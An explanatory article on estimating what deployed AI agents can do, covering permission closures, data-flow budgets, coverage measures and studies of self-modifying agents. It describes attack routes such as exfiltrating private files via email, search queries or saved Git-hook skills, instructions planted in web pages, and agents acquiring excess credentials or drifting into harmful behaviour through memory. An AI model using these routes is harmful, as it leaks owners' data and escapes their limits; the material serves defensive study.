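# Inferring what a deployed AI agent can do: coverage, fuzzing, specification mining and trace clustering

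## What is an agent's operational envelope?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching, opening files, running code or sending messages, and the result of each action shapes the next. The agent's operational envelope is the range of behaviours it shows or could show under stated conditions. People who deploy agents want to know that range before something goes wrong. They can read the agent's permissions, test it, run it on many generated inputs (fuzzing), infer rules from records of its past runs (specification mining), or sort those records into groups (trace clustering). These methods establish different things, and much of the confusion about them comes from failing to distinguish what an agent's owner has written down, what the agent could do, and what people have observed it do.

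### Origins in aviation and driving

The term "envelope" comes from aircraft design, where it means the region of a chart in which an aircraft can fly. The chart typically plots airspeed against altitude or load factor, which is lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight and rises in a tight turn. Outside the envelope, the aircraft stalls, runs short of power or overloads its structure. Under the *Flight maneuvering envelope* rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a transport aeroplane's structure must meet the strength requirements at every combination of speed and load factor within or on the envelope's boundary. During a test programme, crews use the term more narrowly for the part of the design range they have already flown successfully. In aviation, "envelope" can therefore mean either the designed range or the demonstrated one.

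An envelope also depends on the conditions attached to it. For example, an aircraft can fly faster in a dive than its charted top speed for straight and level flight, because gravity adds to the engine's thrust.

Automated driving has a related idea, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the engineering society SAE in defining it as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to operate, including limits of place, time of day, environment and road. NIST, the US standards institute, traces the idea to the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership and describes it as a way for manufacturers to state their design intent. In 2021 NIST proposed an "operating envelope specification" to go with it, a structured description of the driving environment that engineers can use to calculate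 how a vehicle will perform there.

Regulators have taken up the design domain. Draft United Nations rules require a manufacturer to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and surrounding traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A separate draft regulation under a 1958 treaty reached the Secretary-General on 28 July, and the United Nations (2026) then opened a six-month period for objections.

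Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the stated conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for example by handing control back to a driver. Engineers may have to narrow the conditions if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within them.

These ideas only partly carry over to AI agents. A flight envelope has a few axes, each a physical quantity, and engineers usually have good physical reasons to expect that an aircraft that is safe at two nearby speeds is also safe between them. An agent takes in requests, files and web pages. There is no agreed measure of how different two requests are, and changing a few words can produce very different behaviour. An office agent also has no obvious equivalent of the sensor a car uses to detect snow.

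### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is its model, a large language model that takes a text and produces a continuation. The prompt is the instructions that the owner places before each task. Tools are functions that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open a named file. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

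Memory is whatever the harness keeps from one run and supplies to a later one. The surroundings are everything the tools interact with: the file system, the network, the mail server, documents that other people wrote, and the permissions of the account the tools run under.

Many agents obtain tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. The harness connects to a server, requests its list of tools, and gives the model each tool's name, input format and description in ordinary language. When the model writes a call, the harness forwards it to the server, which executes it and returns a result. The agent's owner may therefore not control the code that executes the call, and the model is guided by a description whose accuracy depends on whoever wrote it.

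The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that adopt agents, distinguishes agents from ordinary automation, in which the steps are fixed in advance. An agent is probably appropriate if the owner can state the goal and the limits but not the steps. The lack of fixed steps also makes an agent's envelope hard to find. An engineer can follow a script's branches in its code, but an agent's next step is generated by a model whose weights contain no comparable list of branches.

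### One run, and why the next may differ

Take an office agent with five tools: it can search the web, read a file, write a file, run a script and send email. A user asks it to total the March invoices in euros and send the total to Dana in accounts. One run might go like this:

| Step | Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file | The March invoice list | 38 invoices, 31 in euros and 7 in dollars |
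| 2 | Search the web | Euro–dollar exchange rate on 31 March | A page with that day's rate |
| 3 | Run a script | Convert the 7 dollar amounts, then add up all 38 | €41,260.50 |
| 4 | Write a file | A one-line summary with the total | File saved |
| 5 | Send email | Dana's address and the total | Mail server accepted the message |

A trace is the ordered record of such a run. A full trace also includes the request, the text the model produced between calls, the exact content of each result and the closing message to the user.

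The same request can produce a different trace each time it is run, so one trace is only a sample of the possible ones. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens. For each position it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most probable token, though rounding differences between runs on shared hardware can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. An early difference can affect the rest of the trace, because everything the model produces later depends on the text so far. On a second run the office agent might use an exchange rate from its training data, add the amounts without a script, or stop to ask which Dana the user means. The agent's environment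 can also change between runs, for example if a colleague edits the invoice list or the search returns another page.

Traces are worth keeping because an agent's reply can be a poor guide to its actions. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, a tool that checks agents against their own declarations, and illustrates it with a weather agent. In one failure pattern, the agent politely declines a request outside its job, but the trace contains calls to tools that its owner never declared. A reviewer who saw only the reply would find nothing wrong. In the opposite pattern, a user asks for the current weather in Tokyo and the agent describes the city's general climate without calling its weather tool. These patterns show what to look for, but Red Hat doesn't publish how often either occurs.

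### Declared, possible and observed envelopes

The declared envelope is what the agent's owner says it may do. The office agent's owner might state in a policy that it works on invoices and emails results to colleagues. The possible envelope is everything the agent could do with its current model, tools, permissions, memory and surroundings. If the script tool runs under an account that can delete the invoice archive, deletion may well belong to the possible envelope, regardless of the policy. The observed envelope is what people have seen the agent do, in tests or in use.

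The observed envelope lies inside the possible one as long as the agent and its surroundings have not changed. The declared envelope may leave out things the agent can do, which is the usual safety worry, and may also include things it cannot do, in which case the agent fails at its job.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) formally defines the declared envelope as an "agent operational envelope" with five parts, $\langle \Pi, \Sigma, \Phi, \Gamma, \Lambda \rangle$. The paper's example is an agent that does anti-money-laundering work at a financial firm. The last column of the table applies the same five parts to the office agent.

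| Part | What it fixes | Compliance analyst | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary (Π) | Actions the agent may take | Flag suspicious activity, file two kinds of official report, escalate; no loan approvals or trades | Use the five tools, with email to colleagues only |
| Domain scope (Σ) | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions | Invoices and payments |
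| Safety properties (Φ) | Conditions that must hold in every run | Never reveal a suspicious-activity report to its subject; verify identity before account access | Never email bank details |
| Governance constraints (Γ) | Regulations that bind its decisions | US financial-crime regulations and guidance | Data-protection and bookkeeping law |
| Autonomy level (Λ) | How far it acts without a human | L2 | L2 |

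At autonomy level L0, a human approves every action, and at L1, a human approves the plan. At L2, the agent acts within its bounds and escalates when its confidence is low. At L3, it acts alone within the envelope and reports afterwards.

Tuan and Sanyal treat a trace as an alternating sequence of states and actions. The trace complies if, at every step, the action belongs to Π, the subject matter falls within Σ, and all the conditions in Φ and Γ hold. A higher autonomy level calls for more test scenarios and a higher pass rate, but autonomy is not part of the compliance check.

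The step-by-step form is weak at handling rules about order, such as the paper's own example, "Verify identity before account access". A single state is not enough to check this rule unless it includes a record of earlier steps. The paper's later sections add a temporal logic, a notation for rules containing "always" and "eventually", which can express such requirements.

The pass marks also deserve caution. An agent must pass 95% of its scenarios to be approved, and a human must decide on any agent that scores between 80% and 95%. No agent in the pilot reached 95%. Tuan and Sanyal call both figures illustrative because nobody has yet compared them with incident rates in real use. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The five-part definition of what an owner should write down doesn't depend on these figures.

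The World Economic Forum's playbook contains a looser declared envelope, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. This is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow, and it specifies the agent's scope, authority, controls, required evidence, accountable owners and renewal schedule. The playbook's foreword says that organisations understand what an agent can do and that the difficulty is deciding what to authorise. This seems to overestimate how well organisations understand what their agents can do.

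A design document cannot establish an agent's possible envelope, because the agent's limits depend on how its model, prompts, tools and guardrails interact, as Red Hat points out. A prohibition in the prompt makes a behaviour less likely but does not rule it out. Tools can combine into abilities that none of them has alone, and models and tools change after deployment. Configuration can also cause faults that a list of permitted actions would not reveal. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screening new customers processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a rule for converting names into plain Latin letters dropped the Vietnamese accents.

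### Three kinds of guarantee

An upper bound on an agent's behaviour is a set that contains everything the agent can do, and possibly things it cannot. Suppose the mail server refuses every address outside the company, and the machine that runs the office agent's scripts has no network connection. If these barriers work as described and there is no other route to a mail server, the agent cannot email an outsider, whatever the request and whatever the model produces. Such a bound is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the model, but it can be loose. For example, "it can email any colleague anything it can read" may be a correct upper bound, but we would learn little from it about what the agent is likely to do.

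The barrier has to block an action before the agent takes it. Tuan and Sanyal propose a runtime monitor that observes each event, checks it against the safety properties and then pauses the agent, rolls back or escalates. That works if the agent changed a file that has a backup, but an email has already been sent by the time the monitor responds.

A lower bound on behaviour is a set of things that the agent has been shown to do. One trace is enough to add an item. If the office agent once attached the full invoice list when the user wanted only the total, then it can do so under those conditions, and no number of well-behaved runs removes the item. The weakness is on the other side, since absence from the list proves nothing. Red Hat concedes a version of this for agents with dozens of tools, where ordinary test requests may never exercise some of the legitimate ones. If $L$ is a lower bound,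 $P$ the possible envelope and $U$ an upper bound, then

$$L \subseteq P \subseteq U,$$

and the gap between $L$ and $U$ contains the behaviours about which nobody yet knows.

A statistical bound is a claim, made with a stated confidence, that if requests come from distribution $D$, the probability that a run shows behaviour $B$ is at most $\delta$. To obtain the bound, the tester draws requests from $D$, runs the agent on them and counts the runs that show $B$. The confidence is separate from $\delta$ and reflects the risk that the tester's sample was unrepresentative by chance.

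A guarantee that a property holds on most traces is easily confused with confidence that it holds on all of them. Tuan and Sanyal define a probabilistic check that a property holds on at least a share $1-\delta$ of traces up to a certain length, but describe the result as confidence $1-\delta$ that it holds on all such traces. The definition supports only the first, weaker claim. If $\delta$ is 1%, one run in a hundred may still break the rule, so an agent that handles a thousand requests a day could break it ten times daily.

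Their formula also omits the distribution of inputs, and the number means little without it. A bound based on last month's invoice requests holds for next month's if the requests stay similar, but not if a stranger plants instructions in an invoice, because that person chooses the input to make the agent fail.

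## Do an agent's tools and permissions show what it could do?

An agent's list of tools and permissions is the natural place to look for an upper bound on what it could do in response to any request. Apart from the text of its replies, an agent affects the world only through its tools, and the owner can usually read the list before deployment. To get a bound from the list, the owner also needs an accurate account of what each tool does and a way to work out what the tools make possible together.

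### Computing the closure

The method starts with the effects that each tool has on its own. Rules state which effects together make another effect possible. The auditor adds every effect that the rules derive from effects already in the set, and repeats this until a full pass through the rules adds nothing, at which point the set is called the closure.

Take the office agent without its script tool, and suppose that the mail server accepts any address. An auditor might write four rules:

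| Pass | Ingredients | Effect added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The four tools | Read private files; fetch web pages; save files; email anyone |
| 1 | Read private files + email anyone | Export private data |
| 1 | Fetch web pages + save files | Keep a stranger's text among the company's files |
| 2 | Export private data + fetch web pages | Export private data on instructions hidden in a web page |
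| 2 | Keep a stranger's text among the company's files + read private files | Carry a stranger's instructions into a later run |
| 3 | No further rule applies | Nothing |

The tools have four obvious effects, but combining them brings the total to eight. The agent can export private data just by reading a file and sending an email, both of which its job requires.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version for AI systems. A rule is a pair $(S, T)$: when every ability in $S$ is present, the abilities in $T$ become available. The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ of a starting set $A$ is the smallest set $C$ that contains $A$ and satisfies, for every rule,

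$$S \subseteq C \;\Rightarrow\; T \subseteq C.$$

Every pass except the last adds at least one ability, so the procedure must end. A faster version counts each rule's missing ingredients and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. Its running time grows in proportion to the total size of the rules, so it can compute the closure quickly even for a large system.

Spera proves that a plan for reaching a goal exists exactly when the goal lies in the closure. The proof takes the rules as given, but the auditor's table is missing one. A web search sends the query text to an outside server, so reading files and searching the web together also allow export. If the owner relied on the table and removed the email tool, the agent could still leak the invoice list one query at a time. An auditor who is unsure about a rule should include it, because an unnecessary rule only loosens the bound, while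 a missing rule can make it false.

The list of effects can be wrong too. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how well different kinds of evidence reveal what a tool does. Its system had to decide which tools to reject from a set of eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. With descriptions alone, the system's logical rules were right for 50% of the tools, the same as guessing. Adding records of each tool's calls to the operating system raised this to 81%, and adding trial runs against mock services raised it to 88%. Adding source code lowered it to 81%, because some legitimate administrative tools contain powerful functions. The system never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, whatever the evidence.

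The sample is small (88% is 14 tools out of 16), but the problem with descriptions is general, since a malicious author can change what a tool does and leave its description unchanged. Trial runs show only what a tool did on the inputs somebody tried, which is a lower bound on its effects. Source code can reveal branches that no trial reached, but an owner rarely has the source of a tool that runs on someone else's server.

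### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Suppose the owner splits the office agent in two. One agent can read files but not send email, and the other can send email but not access files. Neither closure contains export, so each agent passes its own check. If the two can exchange messages, together they can export private data.

This is the central point of Spera's paper. A set of abilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden ability, and two safe sets can have an unsafe union. Three abilities are enough for the proof: $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden ability $f$, with the single rule that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Then

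$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

The result depends on rules with more than one prerequisite. If every rule had only one, each derivation would be a chain starting from a single ability in one of the two sets, so the sets together could reach nothing that one of them couldn't reach alone. An ordinary diagram with arrows from each tool to what it enables therefore can't show the danger of combining the sets, so Spera uses a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points at once.

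In a longer example, an agent books a trip to Paris. It starts with two abilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. Eight rules, applied in five passes, produce all twelve abilities in the model. The last to appear is a discounted package, which needs a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance policy together.

Spera, whose methods are under a provisional patent, acknowledges that the mathematics follows from logic of the 1970s and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who approves tools or agents one at a time. They can avoid the problem by computing the closure of the combined set, which is just as easy.

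An auditor can also keep a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations of abilities that become safe if any one ability is removed. Reading private files and emailing anyone form one such set. An auditor can check whether a set is minimal and unsafe by computing one closure for the whole set and one more with each ability left out. Spera therefore appears to be mistaken in classing this check as coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large systems. Listing every such set may well be impractical, though, because a large system can have an enormous number of them.

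Joint requirements are common in ordinary tool use. Spera examined 900 records from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of them. For one benchmark, an automated rule inferred the requirements, and two annotators checked a tenth of the records. The requirements come from everyday tasks, so the figure doesn't show how many combinations are dangerous.

Unlike consequences, permissions combine simply. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026) contains a theorem that if two programs each stay within their own set of permissions, running one after the other needs at most the union of the two sets. This is compatible with Spera's result, because the pair of office agents makes no call outside the union of their permissions. The harm comes from what the permitted calls achieve together, which a list of those calls does not show.

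### When the bound is too loose to help

When the owner restores the script tool, the closure grows to contain nearly everything, because the tool can run any program, and a program can read, delete, encrypt or transmit whatever the account and the machine allow. Removing other tools then makes little difference.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, measured what one coding agent could do by sorting its possible effects into ten classes. The agent could reach all ten at the start of a session. Without the tools named for particular effects, it could still reach five through its shell, a tool that passes typed commands to the operating system. The proportion would differ for another agent or another set of classes, but a list of forbidden tools is weak protection if a general-purpose tool remains.

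An owner can narrow the bound by restricting how the agent may use each tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) defines a capability as an effect type $e$ and a condition $\varphi$ on the arguments, and the harness allows a call only if it matches both. For the office agent, "send email" could become "send email to an address in the company's domain", which stops the agent from emailing data directly to outsiders. "Read a file" could become "read a file in the invoice folder". The harness would then have to find each file's true location before checking the condition, so that the agent couldn't use an indirect path to leave the folder.

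Conditions on arguments work less well for commands. They can limit which commands the agent starts, but only a sandbox (an isolated environment with its own restrictions) limits what a permitted command does next. For an agent that runs code, the useful upper bound on what it could do therefore comes mainly from the sandbox and the permissions of its account.

Even a tight closure doesn't show how skilled an agent is or how likely it is to take a given action. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan), its affordances (what actions the harness lets it express) and its authority (what effects the surrounding system permits). An office agent's script tool may let it submit a program to break into the payroll server, but its model may be unable to write one that works. The closure includes both that break-in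 and a routine email without distinguishing them. A better model or harness can also raise competence without changing the list of tools.

### Following the data from tool to tool

A closure treats the combination of reading and emailing as dangerous, whatever the agent reads. An owner may want to allow both but stop certain data from leaving. Permissions for individual tools cannot do this, because each call may be acceptable by itself. In an example from *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises the two and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, yet it has sent out confidential salary data. Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering.

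Their system, ChainCaps, is a program that sits between the agent and its MCP tool servers and attaches a budget to every piece of data. The budget is the set of destinations that the data may still reach, such as the user's screen, a certain folder or a certain web address. When tool $t$ combines inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into an output $y$, the output's budget is

$$B(y) = \mathrm{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k),$$

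where $\mathrm{Pass}(t)$ is the widest budget that the tool's description allows for its output. Because the rule takes an intersection, data can keep or lose permitted destinations as it moves between tools, but it cannot gain any.

The office agent's owner might allow the invoice list to go only to colleagues and the invoice folder, but allow a public page of exchange rates to go anywhere. The total depends on both sources, so its budget is limited to colleagues and the invoice folder. ChainCaps would let the agent email the total to Dana but block the same email to an outsider, even though the total appears in neither source.

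The theorem is that if ChainCaps lets data reach a destination without a special exemption, every source that contributed to the data allowed that destination from the start. It holds because each source begins with the budget its owner gave it, no step can widen a budget, and the final check requires the destination to be in the budgets of all the contributing data.

The theorem assumes that the tool descriptions are correct, that every relevant call passes through ChainCaps, and that data moves only in ways ChainCaps can track. It does not cover compromised tool servers or covert channels. Anything in the model's context may have influenced its output, so ChainCaps intersects the budgets of everything the model has read. This is cautious but can block legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read the invoice list may be unable to email an outsider about something unrelated. ChainCaps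 wrongly blocked 45% of a set of hard legitimate tasks, and resetting the budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

In the main experiment, five models attempted 56 adversarial and 26 legitimate tasks, three times each. ChainCaps reduced the share of adversarial runs in which attacks succeeded from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, and the models still completed 96–100% of the legitimate runs. Jiang and colleagues chose the tasks to stress combinations of tools, so the success rates without ChainCaps don't estimate how often real workflows leak data. The remaining failures mostly involved scripts and shell commands that move data where ChainCaps doesn't track it, or instructions planted in what the agent reads.

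The tool descriptions matter most. In a separate test, the system blocked every attack when it used expert-written descriptions and 90.9% when it used descriptions written from a checklist. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3%, and the agents completed just half of the legitimate tasks. As with the closure, someone still has to know what each tool does. Developers can also use fuzzing to look for harmful chains that the descriptions miss.

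### Tools and credentials that arrive during use

Many agents load tools as they need them instead of starting with a fixed list. Takashita found that only about 30% of the coding agent's tools were visible at the start of a session, but those tools already gave it all ten classes of effect. An audit of the opening list could miss some effects entirely if the agent has no shell.

An agent can also gain abilities through a tool that hasn't changed. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment is correct, the call is authorised and the provider delivers the order, but the computer comes with an administrator credential and access to the outside network. The transaction records could look the same whether the agent received the read-only role or the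 administrator's. Spending limits don't solve the problem, because an agent might use four aliases to enrol four free workers where the owner intended one. The credential may also keep working after a refund.

Zhu and Wang propose that the harness hold each new resource in quarantine, ask the provider what the resource can do, and activate it only if the agent's total abilities would stay within the owner's limits. Their implementation accepted all 20 legitimate test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Because the sequences were prepared for the evaluation, this result mainly shows that the implementation follows its rules.

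The proposal covers only resource types the owner has registered in advance, because the general problem is undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every permission system, whether someone could eventually acquire a given right. The closure avoids this difficulty because its abilities and rules form a fixed, finite list. If an agent can create accounts that can create further accounts, its abilities may not form such a list.

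### Agents that change their own memory and tools

Some agents are built to improve with use by saving lessons from past tasks, writing new tools or adopting code from the internet. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these self-evolving agents, whose points of risk multiply as they acquire tools and memories, with conventional agents, whose points of risk are fixed at deployment. A tool that proves useful tends to stay in the agent's library even if it is dangerous. In a case study of an open-source agent, the researchers planted 40 harmful changes, and all of them persisted.

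Harm can also arise without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's self-improvement leads to harmful results that nobody intended. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context and its model unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and its rate of harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

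In another experiment, researchers gave seven models short histories of past actions and customer ratings, followed by a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was against the interests of the customer or the company. In a medical case, one advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. The researchers wrote the histories, so the result shows how models respond to misleading histories but not how often such histories arise. In a longer simulation, an agent learned a bad lesson on its own. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and soon afterwards its safety fell sharply.

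These changes wouldn't affect a closure over tools, because it doesn't include memory. When an agent adds tools, the list itself changes. To study this, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool for unpacking archives and later had to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the new tool was vulnerable, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. The team also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn these 371 samples into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of them, and 69% when explicitly told to assess safety first.

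*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The ranges below show how results varied across those models.

| Test | Shao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers with a misleading history | 71.8% on average | 62.5–80% for ten models, 0% for one |
| Unsafe reuse of a tool the agent wrote | 56–76% | 24–56% |
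| Malicious outside code accepted | 93–99.7% | 82–95% |

The newer models reused their own tools more safely but still accepted most of the malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception in the memory test, giving no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, so a misleading history doesn't always make a model answer unsafely. The two teams share members and test designs, and both used a Gemini model to judge the results, so this is not an independent replication.

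### Skills that carry harm into later sessions

A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file, that an agent can retrieve for a later task. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues tested whether skills could carry harmful behaviour from one session to another. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook that sends local configuration files to an outside address, and to save the procedure as standard. A Git hook is a small script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Much later, when somebody asks for the standard hooks in a new project, the agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that sends out that project's configuration file.

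The experiment had 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. Each episode alternated three blocks of malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any harm caused by earlier tasks had to come through the skills. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods of writing skills, all using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

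Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. In 19, the agent retrieved one of these skills in the new session, and in 15 the agent caused harm there. On average, the agents completed a harmful action in 13.1% of new-session tasks. This fell to 1.5% when the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, so most of the harm came from users' earlier requests.

A few malicious tasks may be enough to raise the rate. In two combinations that the team studied more closely, it averaged 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is well above the 1.5% average from harmless exposure, which suggests that results vary considerably between set-ups.

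The team's countermeasure checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. On one agent, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, harm was 5.3% and completion was 52.0%.

### Fixing the ceiling in advance

If an agent's tools and skills keep changing, a bound computed from today's list can be out of date tomorrow. Zhang and Zhang suggest setting the bound on effects instead. When the owner authorises an agent, the owner fixes a ceiling $B$, the set of protected effects that the agent may ever produce under that authorisation. If the agent proposes a set of permissions $P^{\text{prop}}_t$ at time $t$, the system grants at most

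$$P_t = P^{\text{prop}}_t \cap B.$$

The agent's permissions may shrink freely, and they may grow within the ceiling if there is suitable evidence, such as passed tests. Evidence from the agent cannot raise the ceiling, because the agent would then help justify a higher limit on its own permissions.

The owner also lists the kinds of change that leave the authorisation in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's effects would stay below the ceiling. A new task can count as a change even if the model and tools stay the same. For example, a coding agent's mistakes have larger consequences when it moves from testing a program to releasing it.

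Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its protected effects beyond the ceilings that users have set. The guarantee requires a monitor outside the agent's control that checks every protected effect and knows every effect each call could have. Any authority the agent delegates must also stay within a user-set ceiling. An inaccurate description of a tool would break the guarantee, as it would for the closure and ChainCaps, and a provider can make a description inaccurate later by changing the tool. The theorem also doesn't cover information that flows between two permitted effects, so an office agent allowed to read invoices and email outsiders can still send them the invoices.

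## What does behavioural coverage measure?

A bound computed from tools and permissions includes many things that the agent may never do, so owners also run the agent and watch what it does. Coverage is an attempt to measure how thorough this testing has been. The tester lists items, such as the agent's tools, and calculates the share that the tests have exercised. The result depends on what is on the list, and for an agent it isn't obvious what should be.

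### Code coverage

In ordinary software, the items to cover come from the source code. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run, and decision coverage is the share of its branches that they take. Modified condition coverage is stricter. It requires a test for every combination of answers to the yes-or-no conditions inside a decision, so a decision with $n$ conditions needs $2^n$ tests. A test cannot reveal a bug in code that it never runs, so many developers take high coverage as a sign of good tests.

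Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether a suite's coverage predicts how many bugs it catches. For five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines, they drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests, measured each suite's coverage and counted how many small artificial bugs it caught. Larger suites generally had higher coverage and caught more bugs. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was low to moderate. Controlling for size in this way lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to almost zero for a date-handling library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for a document library. Stricter kinds of coverage were little better than statement coverage at predicting how many bugs a suite caught.

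Researchers disagree about how to read this result. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) argues that experimenters should not hold suite size fixed, because size and coverage rise together in practice and small suites hardly ever have high coverage. Either way, coverage is useful for finding where tests are missing, but a high score is weak evidence that the tests are good.

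Code coverage works for only part of an agent, such as the harness, which is ordinary software with branches to count. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) tests the harness and tools by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies, then comparing the trace with the expected steps. Such a test can show that the office agent's harness sends an email correctly when the model requests one, but it can't show when the real model will make that request. Measuring coverage of the model's own code is little help, because the model performs much the same arithmetic for every request, so a single harmless question can run nearly all of that code.

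### Neuron coverage

Some researchers therefore tried counting neurons, the small computing units inside a neural network. For a set of test inputs $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, the same input gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

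The team generated 2,095 test suites, containing more than 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognised digits or objects or steered a car. They altered images to make the networks err, and added a term to the search to raise neuron coverage. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The team warns against generating tests just to raise neuron coverage, but does not call the measure useless.

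An earlier paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), had suggested that the high-coverage tests in studies with better results probably caught faults because the researchers had searched for inputs that cause faults, and that coverage contributed little. The dispute continues over newer measures. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise one for breaking two basic principles of coverage: adding a test should never lower the score, and the order of the tests should not affect it.

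### Five measures for an agent

For agents, the list can come from traces instead of code or neurons. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a system for retesting agents after updates, defines five measures:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{|T_{\text{used}}|}{|T|}, \qquad C_{\text{path}} = \frac{|P_{\text{obs}}|}{|P_{\text{est}}|}, \qquad C_{\text{state}} = 1 - e^{-s/\lambda},$$

$$C_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{|B_{\text{tested}}|}{|B|}, \qquad C_{\text{model}} = \frac{|M_{\text{tested}}|}{|M_{\text{target}}|}.$$

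Here $T$ is the set of tools. A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run, without their arguments, and $P_{\text{est}}$ is an estimate of all feasible paths. A state combines the agent's position in its workflow, its stored variables and its recent conversation. The tester simplifies states so that similar ones count as one, and $s$ is the number of distinct simplified states in the traces. The constant $\lambda$ is the number of such states the tester expects from this type of agent. A boundary is a tool parameter with its extreme values, such as an empty list of recipients. $M_{\text{target}}$ is the set of models the agent is meant to support.

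Suppose the owner of the office agent runs 20 tests, with these results:

| Measure | What the tests reached | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 4 of 5 tools; no test used web search | 0.80 |
| Path | 8 of an estimated 12 paths | 0.67 |
| State | 30 states, with $\lambda$ set to 40 | 0.53 |
| Boundary | Extreme values for 3 of 10 parameters | 0.30 |
| Model | 1 of 2 supported models | 0.50 |

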